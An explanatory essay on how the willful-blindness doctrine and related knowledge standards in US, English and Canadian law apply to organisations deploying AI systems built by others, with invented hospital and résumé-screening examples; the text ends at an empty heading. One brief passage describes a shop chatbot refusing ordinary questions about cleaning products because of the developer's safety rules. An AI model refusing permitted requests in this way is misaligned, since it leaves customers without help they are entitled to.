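# Willful blindness and what AI deployers must find out before using a system they did not build

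## Who knows what when an AI system changes hands

Willful blindness is a legal doctrine under which courts treat people as knowing a fact because they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. The doctrine matters for artificial intelligence because many organisations use systems they did not build. A hospital or an employer typically buys a finished product from a supplier, which rents the underlying model from someone else, so the people with the best evidence of how the system fails may work for a company the buyer has no contract with. When the system hurts someone, the buyer will often say, truthfully, that nobody mentioned the fault. Whether that helps the buyer depends on what it knew or suspected, what it could have found out, and which law the injured person invokes.

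### The chain and two examples

A developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and ends up in many different products. An integrator builds a product on that model. A deployer uses the product in its own work or offers it to the people it serves. The affected person experiences the result but had no part in making it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe the same four links and add that one chain may contain several integrators, working in sequence or side by side. The labels vary. Reed and colleagues call the integrator a "deployer", while the EU's AI Act uses "provider" for whoever develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name, which can cover both the developer and the integrator.

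In one invented case, an employer with a few thousand staff buys a résumé-ranking tool. The integrator, a small recruitment-software firm, sends each résumé and the job description to a large developer's language model and turns the answer into a score. Recruiters read from the top of the ranked list and rarely reach the bottom. In a second invented case, a hospital buys a patient-alert tool. Its integrator feeds nurses' notes and vital signs to another company's general-purpose model, and the tool pages the ward when a patient seems to be getting worse.

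Suppose each developer found a fault in its model during testing, but neither buyer has heard about it. The model behind the résumé tool marks people down for gaps in employment even when instructed to ignore the gaps, which would disadvantage parents and people who have been ill. The model behind the alert tool sometimes drops a negation in heavily abbreviated notes, so "not responding to fluids" becomes "responding to fluids" and the tool sends no page.

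Hospitals already buy alert tools in large numbers. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report survey results for American acute care hospitals outside the federal system. In 2024, 71% of them used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records, and roughly nine in ten of those used it to predict the course or risks of inpatients' illness. Of the hospitals using such tools, 80% had some from the company that supplies their records software, 52% had some from other outside firms and 50% had built some themselves. (The survey counts older statistical risk scores along with newer systems, and it gives no figure for tools that rest on general-purpose models.)

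For hiring, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces how information is passed along under the AI Act. The model's developer gives documentation to the firm that builds the application. That firm writes instructions for use for the human resources department, which must be able to explain its decisions to applicants. When the department explains a rejection, it therefore draws on instructions that one company wrote from another company's description of its model, and either document can leave out a fault.

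### What each party can see

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how the model did on internal evaluations, but they keep much of this to themselves. Some of their reasons are legitimate, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping a model secure. But developers have been disclosing less. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) cites a Stanford index that scores them on 100 indicators of transparency, where the average fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. Developers, in turn, don't see how the model is used on the ward. A developer may know all about the dropped negations without knowing that a hospital relies on its model to call a nurse at night.

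The integrator deals with both sides but often can't put together what each knows. *LLMs in the Real World* (2026) argues that firms selling software built on other companies' models do not necessarily understand how their own product works, and that their engineers easily assume a model from a company like Microsoft or Meta is on the market because it "works". Even a skilled integrator sees mainly its own layer. *Position is Power* (2025) makes this point about system prompts, the standing instructions that a firm places ahead of whatever the user types. Each firm in the chain can add its own instructions, which can change the model's behaviour a good deal, and each can see only what it added. For example, the résumé integrator that adds "ignore employment gaps" cannot read the full set of instructions.

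*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that an update to a base model may introduce new errors into a product without the deploying organisation knowing or being able to reverse the change. For example, a hospital that tested its alert tool in March may be using a different version in June.

The deployer knows how the system will be used. The hospital knows how its nurses abbreviate, which wards are short-staffed at night and how many alerts the staff ignore. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, observe that some risks arise only when a model runs with particular tools in a particular setting, so the developer cannot fully anticipate them. The deployer therefore has something to find out too, and hospitals vary in how thoroughly they look. In the survey that Chang and colleagues report, 82% of hospitals using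 predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, but only 71% had evaluated all or most of them. For bias, the figures were 74% and 57%. Perhaps more telling, 15% answered "don't know" when asked whether they had evaluated accuracy, and 21% when asked about bias, although the survey went to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology. MedTech Dive, reporting on a related study, adds that hospitals that developed their own models were more likely to test them locally. Those hospitals probably have more data scientists, but the hospitals with the most inside information about a model are still the ones that test most.

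Applicants and patients know the least about an AI system. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven kinds of resource that developers and deployers have and a person seeking evidence lacks, including the model, its data, the design documents, the logs of what the system did and the computing power to test it. Even an employer that knows far less than the developer can compare the scores of every applicant it has ranked, which a rejected applicant cannot do.

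### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) call the point in a supply chain beyond which a given firm cannot see the "accountability horizon". A firm generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those partners deal with. Beyond that, it may not know who is involved or where the data goes.

Several features of the trade limit how far each firm can see along the supply chain. The big providers sell access to their models over a network, on standard-form contracts, with few checks on who the customer is or what the customer intends. They depend very little on any one customer, while a customer may depend on them for a critical function, so the customer has little leverage to get questions answered. The chain can also change from one run to the next, because one service's output may determine which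 other service receives the data. When something goes wrong upstream, firms downstream may notice only that the product is behaving oddly, and then struggle to find where the trouble began.

Cobbe and colleagues conclude that a proper risk assessment requires knowing both how a system was developed and how people use it, and that in many supply chains no single firm knows enough about both. They doubt that laws built on risk management suit such chains at all.

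Their paper is a conceptual argument and does not measure how far real firms can see. It also says that firms partly create the horizon themselves, because providers write contracts that let them keep control of the technology while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Reed and colleagues likewise suggest that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves mostly for commercial confidentiality. This matters a great deal for any law that depends on what a firm knows. An employer whose integrator refuses to name the underlying model has reached a real limit on what it can find out, while an employer that never asked doesn't know where that limit is.

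### What the supply-chain map measured

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) tries to trace the chain from public documents. The researchers began with 36 model providers and searched Google for each name with words such as "partnership" and "acquisition", month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to process more than 13,000 of the resulting pages and extract each pair of organisations and the relationship between them. After the researchers merged duplicate names and dropped rarely mentioned ones, 4,520 actors and 37,472 links remained. They reviewed 50 extracted relationships by hand. Forty-five were right on every field, one had the wrong status, and they could not check the source for the other four.

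The ties between companies are concentrated around a few firms. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth account for 80% of the ties. Among the 1,204 companies in the part of the network that concerns models, the best-connected tenth account for about 85%, and the ties are as concentrated as they would be if about 28 firms split them equally. OpenAI has 852 organisations within two steps downstream of it and Anthropic has 924, counting only ties in which one organisation supplies another. A deployer can end up using a model from a company it has no contract with. For example, IBM rents OpenAI's models when a client's application needs a larger one.

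Cen and colleagues describe the gaps in their map at length. Their sources are mostly in English, private deals are missing, and coverage is densest near the model providers because the search started there. About 80% of the links rely on a single document. Each link records a reported relationship regardless of its size, so the concentration figures are not market shares. A regional hospital that licenses an alert tool from a small vendor would probably not appear on the map. The study shows who deals with whom, not who has told whom about a fault, so it can't confirm the accountability horizon. It does show why the horizon is a concern, since one undisclosed fault in a popular model could be built into hundreds of products whose buyers have never dealt with the developer.

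### Five legal positions

Once someone is hurt, the deployer's state of mind may decide the case. Part of the usual ranking comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent dispute. Rantanen (2011) quotes the key passage, in which the Court placed willful blindness above recklessness and negligence and cited the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes, for the lower two. With actual knowledge at the top and strict liability at the bottom, there are five positions. For the hospital they look like this:

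1. Actual knowledge: the hospital is aware of the fault, because its safety officer has read the developer's test report.
2. Willful blindness: the hospital believes that the tool very probably has such a fault and deliberately avoids confirming it, say by telling the integrator not to send the report.
3. Recklessness: the hospital is conscious of a substantial and unjustified risk that the tool will miss patients, and switches it on anyway.
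4. Negligence with constructive knowledge: the hospital did not know, but a reasonable hospital in its place would have known and taken more care.
5. Strict liability: the hospital's knowledge is irrelevant, because liability does not depend on fault.

A willfully blind hospital and a reckless one may have the same papers on file, so the order does not depend on how much information a hospital has. The willfully blind hospital differs in that it believes more strongly that the fault exists and acts to avoid proof of it.

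How much a claimant must prove about a defendant's state of mind depends on the claim. Quinn Emanuel's *Inducement of Patent Infringement* explains that a company that infringes a patent directly is strictly liable, but one that induces somebody else to infringe is liable only on proof of intent. When two companies are involved with the same product and the same patent, ignorance may therefore protect the one accused of inducement but not the direct infringer.

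### Three kinds of hazard

It also matters who, if anyone, had already identified the hazard. Sometimes nobody has, and Reed and colleagues give two ways this happens. A firm may create a risk without realising it, or the risk may come from the interaction of several firms' components and show up only in use. Hopkins and colleagues describe a shop whose customer-service chatbot refuses ordinary questions about cleaning products or BB guns because the model's developer built in safety rules meant for other settings, even though each component works as its maker intended. Asking the supplier will not reveal a hazard like this, so the deployer's duty, if it has one, is to test and monitor the system. The deployer may well be the first to learn of the problem. Negligence law can apply only if reasonable testing or monitoring would have exposed it.

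In both invented cases, the developer knows about a hazard and the deployer does not. The deployer might learn about it by asking, so its duty shifts towards asking and then dealing sensibly with the answer, including a vague answer or a refusal. Willful blindness is also most likely to come up in this situation, because proof of the hazard exists and somebody could send it to the deployer.

A third kind of hazard is already public because a researcher has published it or a regulator has warned about it. The deployer can read about it without having to ask anyone. Ignorance is hardest to excuse here, since constructive knowledge covers what a reasonable deployer would have found. But a public warning usually names the model, while the deployer knows its tool by the integrator's brand. If a newspaper reports that a certain language model penalises gaps in employment, an employer can connect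 the story to its own résumé rankings only if it has found out which model its tool runs on.

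## When avoiding the facts counts as knowing them

An employer may not know which model its résumé tool runs on because it never wondered, or because it preferred not to find out. American federal courts distinguish the two with the test that the U.S. Supreme Court set out in *Global-Tech v. SEB*. The defendant must "subjectively believe" that the fact is highly probable and must "take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". "Subjectively" means that the defendant actually believed this, whatever a reasonable person would have believed.

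### The copied fryer

SEB, a French appliance maker, obtained a U.S. patent in 1991 for a home deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. In 1997 Sunbeam, an American competitor, asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except the cosmetic features. SEB had made that fryer for sale abroad, so it carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote in August 1997 that the design infringed none of the patents he had found. Pentalpha started selling to Sunbeam that month, and Sunbeam undercut SEB's price.

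SEB sued Sunbeam in March 1998. Sunbeam told Pentalpha about the lawsuit in April, and Pentalpha then supplied two more American retailers. When SEB later sued Pentalpha, it claimed among other things that Pentalpha had induced its customers to infringe the patent. Inducement requires knowing that the customers' acts infringe. Pentalpha answered that it hadn't known of the patent before April 1998, and SEB had no direct evidence to the contrary. The jury found for SEB, and the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, upheld the verdict on the ground that Pentalpha had "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent.

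The Supreme Court, by eight votes to one, rejected that reasoning but upheld the result. It held that a defendant must believe the fact is highly probable and must make active efforts to avoid learning it, so indifference to a known risk is not enough. A jury could have found both the belief and the avoidance in this case. Pentalpha had researched the market and thought well enough of SEB's technology to copy it. Its chief executive, John Sham, was a named inventor on many U.S. patents and knew that goods made for foreign markets usually lack U.S. markings. The justices found his silence towards the lawyer "even more telling", and could imagine no motive for it except to "manufacture a claim of plausible deniability". When asked at trial whether the lawyer would have done better with the full story, Sham replied only that patent searches are not easy and that this was why he hired attorneys.

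However, no jury applied the two-part test to Pentalpha. The trial judge had instructed the jurors under a different standard, and the Supreme Court refused to send the case back because Pentalpha had not challenged the instructions on appeal. The decision therefore establishes that a jury may infer willful blindness from facts like these, but another jury might have found Pentalpha not liable.

### American, English and Canadian versions

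The Court took its test from decades of criminal cases. The best known is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). A stranger in a Tijuana bar asked Jewell and a friend whether they wanted to buy marijuana, then offered them $100 to drive a car over the border. Jewell drove it into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he did not know the drugs were there. Some evidence suggested that this was true, but only because he knew about the compartment and deliberately avoided finding out what was in it. The trial judge told the jurors that they could convict if Jewell's ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. They convicted him, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction.

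Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that deliberately avoiding the truth is innocent unless the person has some idea what the truth is. For example, a child on holiday in Mexico might decide to carry home a gift-wrapped package from his mother without opening it, and nobody would consider him a smuggler. Kennedy also thought the trial judge should have told the jurors to acquit if Jewell actually believed the car held no drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, covers both points. Jurors must find that the defendant was aware of a high probability of the fact and deliberately avoided the truth. They may not find knowledge if the defendant actually believed the opposite or was simply "negligent, careless, or foolish".

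Kennedy preferred the definition in section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code. Under the Code, a person knows a fact when "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. The definition does not require the person to have avoided learning the fact. A manager who thinks a tool very probably has a fault, and keeps using it, knows of the fault in the Code's sense, whether or not anyone turned down a report. The *Global-Tech* test is harder for a claimant to satisfy because it also requires deliberate actions to avoid learning the fact.

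English lawyers speak of "blind-eye knowledge", after Admiral Nelson, who put a telescope to his blind eye at the battle of Copenhagen so as not to see what he knew was there. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Manifest Shipping Company Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Company Ltd (Star Sea)* (2001). After fire wrecked a cargo ship, the insurers refused to pay, arguing that the owners had turned a blind eye to the ship being unfit for sea, but the insurers lost. The case digest *Manifest Shipping Co Ltd v Uni-Polaris Shipping Co Ltd and Others* quotes Lord Scott's test, which combines a suspicion that certain facts may exist with a decision to take no step to confirm them. Lord Scott added that the suspicion must be firmly grounded and aimed at specific facts, so the English test is probably closer to the American one, which requires belief in a high probability, than their wording suggests.

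Canadian law differs from the others in that willful blindness can defeat even an honest belief. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sansregret* (1985), a man broke into his former girlfriend's home at night with a butcher's knife and terrorised her until, to calm him down, she appeared to agree to sex. He knew that she had gone to the police after a similar incident. The trial judge acquitted him of rape because he honestly believed she had consented. The appeal court convicted him and the Supreme Court agreed, holding that an accused cannot preserve an honest belief by willful blindness. Alexi, a legal-research company, quotes the court's definition, under which a willfully blind person sees the need for an inquiry and declines to make it "because he does not wish to know the truth". A Canadian employer that suspected its tool of bias, refused to look and then sincerely came to trust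 it would probably be found to have known about the bias, though an American employer might escape that finding.

### Belief in a particular fact

The employer with the résumé tool might behave in one of three ways. An incurious employer never thinks to ask about bias. At a wary employer, the head of recruitment notices that people returning from parental leave keep landing at the bottom of the list, suspects that the model marks them down for the gap, and turns down the integrator's offer of its test report. A staging employer has the same suspicion and commissions an outside audit, but first removes every applicant with an employment gap from the data.

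The incurious employer very likely believes that AI makes mistakes, as almost everyone does, but that is not a belief in the fact at issue. Suppose a hiring model could have a hundred different faults, each with an independent 3% chance of being present. The chance of at least one fault is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. An employer that reasoned this way would be nearly certain that something was wrong with its tool, yet would think any given fault, including the penalty for gaps, very unlikely. If near-certainty about "something" were enough, every organisation that used AI and left a question unasked would be willfully blind to whatever later went wrong, and the doctrine would cover negligence under a harsher name.

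The *Star Sea* insurers failed for this reason. They said the ship was unfit because her master was incompetent and the dampers that should have cut off air to the fire were defective. Lord Clyde, one of the judges in the House of Lords, found no sign that the owners had suspected the dampers, or had suspected the master of any incompetence, let alone of incompetence "in the particular respect which mattered". American courts have taken a similar line on websites that host other people's uploads. Ochoa (2026) explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that a host keeps its statutory protection from copyright claims even if it knows in general that users infringe, and risks losing it only when it learns of specific infringing material.

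The legal rule determines which fact counts. If the employer is sued for telling applicants that its tool ignores employment gaps, willful blindness requires that the employer believed it highly probable that the statement was false. The employer need not have known anything about how the model produces its scores.

The wary employer has the right kind of belief, since it suspects a named fault in a named tool, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Courts put no percentage on "high probability". The nearest thing to a measure is a line from the English scholar Glanville Williams that both American courts quote, under which willful blindness applies only where one could almost say that the defendant actually knew. A head of recruitment who has seen two disappointing rankings has a hunch. One who has seen thirty strong candidates with gaps ranked below weak candidates without them, and has complained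 about it to a colleague, is much closer to the standard. With the staging employer, the removal of the data is itself evidence of belief, because people rarely go to the trouble of hiding data they expect to be harmless. (They might have another reason, such as a privacy rule against sharing medical leave records, but then one would expect them to have told the auditor what was missing.)

### Whether failing to ask is an action

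"Deliberate actions" suggests that the defendant must do something, and in *Global-Tech* the Supreme Court faulted the Federal Circuit for not requiring "active efforts" to avoid knowledge. Yet the footnote supporting the two-part test cites an Eighth Circuit case in which ignorance was deliberate because the defendant had facts pointing to crime and "intentionally failed to investigate". It also cites a Seventh Circuit case about strong suspicion combined with "active indifference to the truth". The justices did not explain how these cases fit with their own objection to indifference. The most natural reconciliation is that an omission counts if the person saw a reason to inquire and chose not to in order to stay ignorant.

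English and Canadian judges say this more plainly. Lord Scott's formula requires only a decision not to inquire. In *R. v. Briscoe (M.E.) et al* (2010), a man had helped others who kidnapped, raped and murdered a 13-year-old girl, and the trial judge acquitted him without considering whether he had been willfully blind to what they intended. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial. It said a willfully blind person sees the need for further inquiries and deliberately chooses not to make them, and added that willful blindness "is not simply a failure to inquire".

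The incurious employer made no such choice, so it is not willfully blind in any of these countries, but it may still lose its case. *Opus Labour Services Limited & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), an English tax case in the Upper Tribunal, concerned a recruitment company that bought payroll services from five suppliers in about a year, all of which were part of a fraud on value added tax. A company cannot reclaim that tax on a purchase if it "knew or should have known" that the purchase was connected with fraud. The first tribunal found that the director, Jason Giller, had no actual knowledge and, "with some reservations", that he had not turned a blind eye either. His approach was "one of simply not caring" whether his suppliers were fraudsters. The company still lost because a reasonable businessman would have known, and the Upper Tribunal dismissed its appeal in July 2026. The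 company would have kept its tax credit under a rule limited to actual knowledge and its equivalents.

The wary employer acted when it refused the report it was offered. Its reasons for refusing also matter. According to the Ninth Circuit's commentary on its model instruction, prosecutors need not prove that the defendant's motive for avoiding the truth was to have a defence later. But a judge may tell jurors that a failure to investigate was not deliberate if the defendant was, for example, afraid for her safety. By analogy, an employer that refused the report because it came with a confidentiality agreement forbidding it to warn applicants would have a respectable explanation, at least if it then looked for the answer some other way. Having nobody to read the report is a weaker explanation, since the employer could have accepted it and found somebody.

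If the integrator had never offered a report and the head of recruitment had let the matter drop, an American court could rule either way. A claimant would want evidence that the head of recruitment chose not to find out, such as an email telling a colleague not to raise the subject with the vendor.

The employer that staged its audit resembles Pentalpha. Both hired an expert and withheld the fact the expert needed to give a useful opinion. If the employer's staff had studied the missing data and understood it, the employer had actual knowledge, and the claimant doesn't need the willful blindness doctrine. If they only guessed what the data would show, the doctored audit clearly satisfies the second part of the test. The employer may say that it believed the clean result. American jurors would have to acquit on a charge requiring knowledge if they thought that might be true, but they would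 have reason to doubt it, since the employer chose what the auditor saw.

### Whose belief counts inside a company

In the fryer case, the suspicion and the concealment were both the chief executive's, and *Opus Labour* involved only one director. An employer with a few thousand staff is harder to treat as a single mind. Suppose a junior recruiter works out that the tool marks applicants down for gaps and tells nobody, while a procurement officer who has never heard of the problem declines the integrator's report because it is 200 pages long. The company as a whole believed there was a fault and refused to look, but no single employee did both.

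American federal courts generally attribute to a company what an employee knows and does within the scope of the job. So if the recruiter had been the one to refuse the report, the company could be willfully blind even though its directors knew nothing. English law has traditionally been narrower, counting only the knowledge and acts of people senior enough to represent the company, although this varies with the rule in question. In the *Star Sea*, Lord Clyde considered only the people "whose states of mind may be attributed" to the insured company.

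Some American courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. The case usually cited for this "collective knowledge" doctrine is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). A customer had repeatedly withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank had not reported the withdrawals as the law required. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a jury instruction that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The argument for the doctrine is that large companies divide up their work, and without such a rule they could spread knowledge among so many employees that nobody was responsible for it.

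In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to use collective knowledge to prove that a company had knowingly submitted false claims to the government. It was concerned that jurors could assemble a guilty state of mind from employees who had each acted innocently. This objection seems especially strong for willful blindness. Three employees who each know a third of the story do, in some sense, give the company the whole story. But combining the recruiter's suspicion with the procurement officer's wish to avoid a long read doesn't produce a decision to avoid the truth about gaps.

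If a manager deliberately keeps recruiters away from procurement so that bad news never reaches anyone who can act on it, that manager probably meets both the belief and avoidance requirements, so there is no need to rely on collective knowledge. The case is harder if the company is badly organised but nobody planned it that way, and a claimant is then likely to do better with negligence.

### Whether looking away is as bad as knowing

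In *Jewell*, the Ninth Circuit gave two justifications for counting willful blindness as knowledge. The first is that people ordinarily say they know things of which they are not completely certain, so someone who thinks a fact highly probable can be said to know it. The second is that deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge are equally culpable. The Supreme Court repeated versions of both in *Global-Tech*. If the first is right, the second is unnecessary because the defendant knew the fact. Otherwise, judges are punishing people for a state of mind the statute doesn't mention, on the ground that it seems as bad as knowledge.

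Kennedy, by then on the Supreme Court, was the lone dissenter in *Global-Tech*, and this was his main complaint. He argued that someone can think a product highly likely to infringe a patent, yet conclude that it doesn't, and so not know that it does. He also thought judges should not widen a statute by analogy. He cited Douglas Husak and Craig Callender's *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis* (1994), which disputes that wilful ignorance is always as blameworthy as knowledge. The paper argues that even where it is, punishing it under a statute that names knowledge violates the principle that criminal offences must be laid down in advance. The *Jewell* majority had answered a similar objection by saying that it assumed, without proving, that "knowingly" means positive knowledge. Congress wrote the drug statute after courts had read the word more broadly, and gave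 no sign that it objected. The fryer case allows a further answer, because the patent provision does not contain the word "know" and the Court itself had inferred the requirement.

Kennedy thought that courts could convict people like Sham without the doctrine, because a jury may treat efforts to avoid confirmation as evidence that the person already knew. The Ninth Circuit majority's answer was that many drug couriers can truthfully say they had no positive knowledge of their load, and jurors who believed them would have to acquit or ignore the law.

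Kennedy asked whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is morally as bad as one who knowingly arranges perjury. He pointed to two papers in which the answer depends on the person's reasons. David Luban's *Contrived Ignorance* (1999) contrasts a fox, who means to do wrong and arranges not to know so as to have a defence, with an ostrich, who looks away from an unpleasant choice and might have behaved well if forced to face it. The fox is at least as blameworthy as someone who knows, but the ostrich may be less so. If the wary employer would have switched off the tool after reading the report, it is an ostrich. But nobody can check what an ostrich would have done, and a fox has an incentive to claim to be one.

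Deborah Hellman's *Willfully Blind for Good Reason* (2009) argues that some people are right to stay ignorant. Her main example is the defence lawyer, whose clients need an advocate who is not also their judge. Employers can have good reasons too. Many deliberately avoid recording who has children or has been ill so that managers can't use the information against applicants, though this makes it harder to discover that a tool disadvantages those groups. But a good reason for not knowing one thing doesn't justify not knowing another. These employers can still read the integrator's test report, because it contains totals and reveals nothing about any particular applicant.

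Alexander Sarch's *Criminally Ignorant* (2019) defends only the narrower claim that willful blindness is as bad as knowledge when the decision to stay ignorant was itself a serious enough breach of a duty to find out. He accepts that treating such people as knowing is a legal fiction, but thinks the fiction is justified in those cases. His account explains why the child with the gift-wrapped package is innocent and why it is worse for a hospital to ignore a possible danger to patients than for a shop to ignore a possible fault in its chatbot. The objection is that juries aren't told to apply this account. Neither part of the *Global-Tech* test concerns how weighty the duty was, and the content of that duty is still unsettled for AI deployers.

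The majority's claim of equal blame is most convincing for the staging employer, which worked to deceive an auditor and anyone who relied on the audit. It is less convincing for the wary employer, whose blame seems to depend on how much it suspected, why it refused and how many people it left at risk. Kennedy saw such uncertainty as a reason to leave the matter to legislatures. He added that retribution has no place in patent law, whose purpose is to promote progress. The majority replied that it could not see how progress required protecting people who encourage infringement while taking care not to learn of it.

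### Where knowledge is too much or too little

Willful blindness can only satisfy a requirement of knowledge. A claimant does not need to prove it when a rule requires less than knowledge, such as carelessness or no fault at all, and proving it is not enough when a rule requires more, as *Cox Communications v. Sony* showed in March 2026.

Ochoa recounts the record companies' case against Cox, an internet access provider. In 2013 and 2014, the companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a policy of thirteen escalating responses, but in those two years it cut off only 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial on damages but agreed that Cox was liable for contributing to the infringement because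 it had kept serving customers it knew were repeat infringers.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Seven justices held that a service provider is liable for contributing to its users' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that a claimant can prove this intent only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Cox had done neither, and knowing about the infringement was not enough. The other two justices would have left room for a broader claim of aiding and abetting, but thought Cox lacked the intent for that too. If actual knowledge of thousands of infringements is not enough for liability, willful blindness to them is not enough either.

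Suppose a design company offers customers an image generator built on someone else's model, and some of them use it to copy protected characters. After *Cox*, the company is not a contributory infringer just because it knows about the copying or is treated as knowing. It must also encourage the copying, or the tool must have little other use. The company may still be liable as a direct infringer if a court finds that it made the copies itself. Ochoa objects that the majority relied on a case about video recorders, whose maker had no dealings with buyers after the sale, whereas a service provider has a continuing relationship with its customers and can learn which ones infringe. A company running an AI tool is in the provider's position and may have logs of every request. *Global-Tech* remains good law after *Cox* because Pentalpha had actively encouraged Sunbeam's sales, and the dispute was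 about whether it knew of the patent.

Criminal complicity has a similar limit. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* explains that someone who helps with a crime is generally liable only if their purpose is for the crime to succeed, and it compares two prosecutions. Managers of the classified-advertising site Backpage edited prostitution ads to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderators, and the prosecution led to several convictions through jury verdicts or guilty pleas. FedEx allegedly kept shipping for illegal online pharmacies after warnings from two federal agencies and Congress, but it gave them the same service as everyone else, and prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial. A deployer that suspects a few customers of misuse but serves all customers alike looks more like FedEx. In Canada, the Supreme Court said in *Briscoe* that a helper needs both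 knowledge of the crime and an intention to assist, and that willful blindness can substitute only for the knowledge.

### Claims that could realistically reach a deployer

Government billing is probably the biggest legal risk. The False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for federal money, defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. Suppose the hospital also buys a tool that suggests billing codes for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. The hospital's compliance officer notices that bills have gone up since the tool arrived, suspects the tool is inventing diagnoses, and cancels a planned review. If the claims were false, the officer's conduct fits "deliberate ignorance", and if the government could not prove deliberate avoidance, it could argue reckless disregard instead. Criminal health care fraud requires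 more, but the Ninth Circuit's commentary on deliberate ignorance discusses its use in a prosecution for that crime.

False statements can also create liability, and this is the most relevant risk for the staging employer. If it tells investors or advertises that an independent audit found no bias, someone who relied on the statement and lost money may sue for fraud. Fraud claims usually require that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and the emails about which data to remove would be the main evidence. A deployer that offers a tool to its own customers could also face a claim for inducing patent infringement, under the same standard that applied to Pentalpha.

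Some regulatory offences require knowledge of a physical danger. The same Ninth Circuit commentary mentions a defendant who knew that a condominium's ceilings very probably contained asbestos and avoided finding out. A deployer could be in a similar position if it used an AI tool to inspect buildings and ignored signs that the tool was missing a hazard, but only under a statute that makes it a crime to act knowingly.

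If a patient dies because the hospital's alert tool drops a negation, prosecutors are more likely to consider recklessness than knowledge, but past cases are discouraging even for that charge. Just Security notes that an Indiana jury acquitted Ford of reckless homicide over fires in its Pinto cars, although prosecutors argued that executives knew of the design flaw. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the distracted backup driver and not the company. By contrast, a California jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of second-degree murder after her dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs, or been out of control, in about thirty earlier incidents. A hospital's position would resemble hers only if it had ignored many specific warnings.

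The doctrine may matter less to the rejected applicant than it first appears, because an applicant is more likely to sue over the discriminatory effect of the rankings or the employer's carelessness in choosing and checking the tool. Neither claim requires proof that the employer knew about the gap penalty.

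## What a deployer should have known

A patient who sues a hospital for negligence can rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what the hospital should have known. The dispute is then about how much a careful hospital would have done to find out.

### Reason to know and should know

The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), a summary of American case law by the judges, practitioners and professors of the American Law Institute, distinguishes two phrases for constructive knowledge in section 12. People have "reason to know" a fact when the information they already hold would lead a reasonable person to infer it, or to act as if it were true. They "should know" a fact when a reasonable person would have discovered it while carrying out a duty to somebody else, and only this standard carries a duty to investigate.

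Suppose that in the alert tool's first month, nurses file six reports of patients who got worse without the tool sending a page, and in every case the patient's notes contained an abbreviated "not". The reports are in one folder, but nobody has read them together. This hospital has reason to know about the dropped negations because it could infer the problem from reports it already has. A hospital that installed the tool last week has no such reports and no reason to know. It should still know if a reasonable hospital would have checked the tool before relying on it at night, which could easily be the case because hospitals owe their patients a duty of care.

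The choice of phrase can decide a case. Under section 388 of the same Restatement, someone who supplies equipment for others to use must warn of dangers they know or have reason to know about, but a supplier who has seen no sign of trouble does not have to look for it. A deployer bound by a contract or statute that uses "reason to know" is in a similar position, and may prefer that wording for this reason.

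The employer with the résumé tool can argue instead that it owes applicants no duty of this kind. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that American negligence law requires people to avoid causing purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances, and a lost chance at a job is mostly an economic loss. A rejected applicant would probably do better suing under a discrimination statute.

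### How much looking is enough

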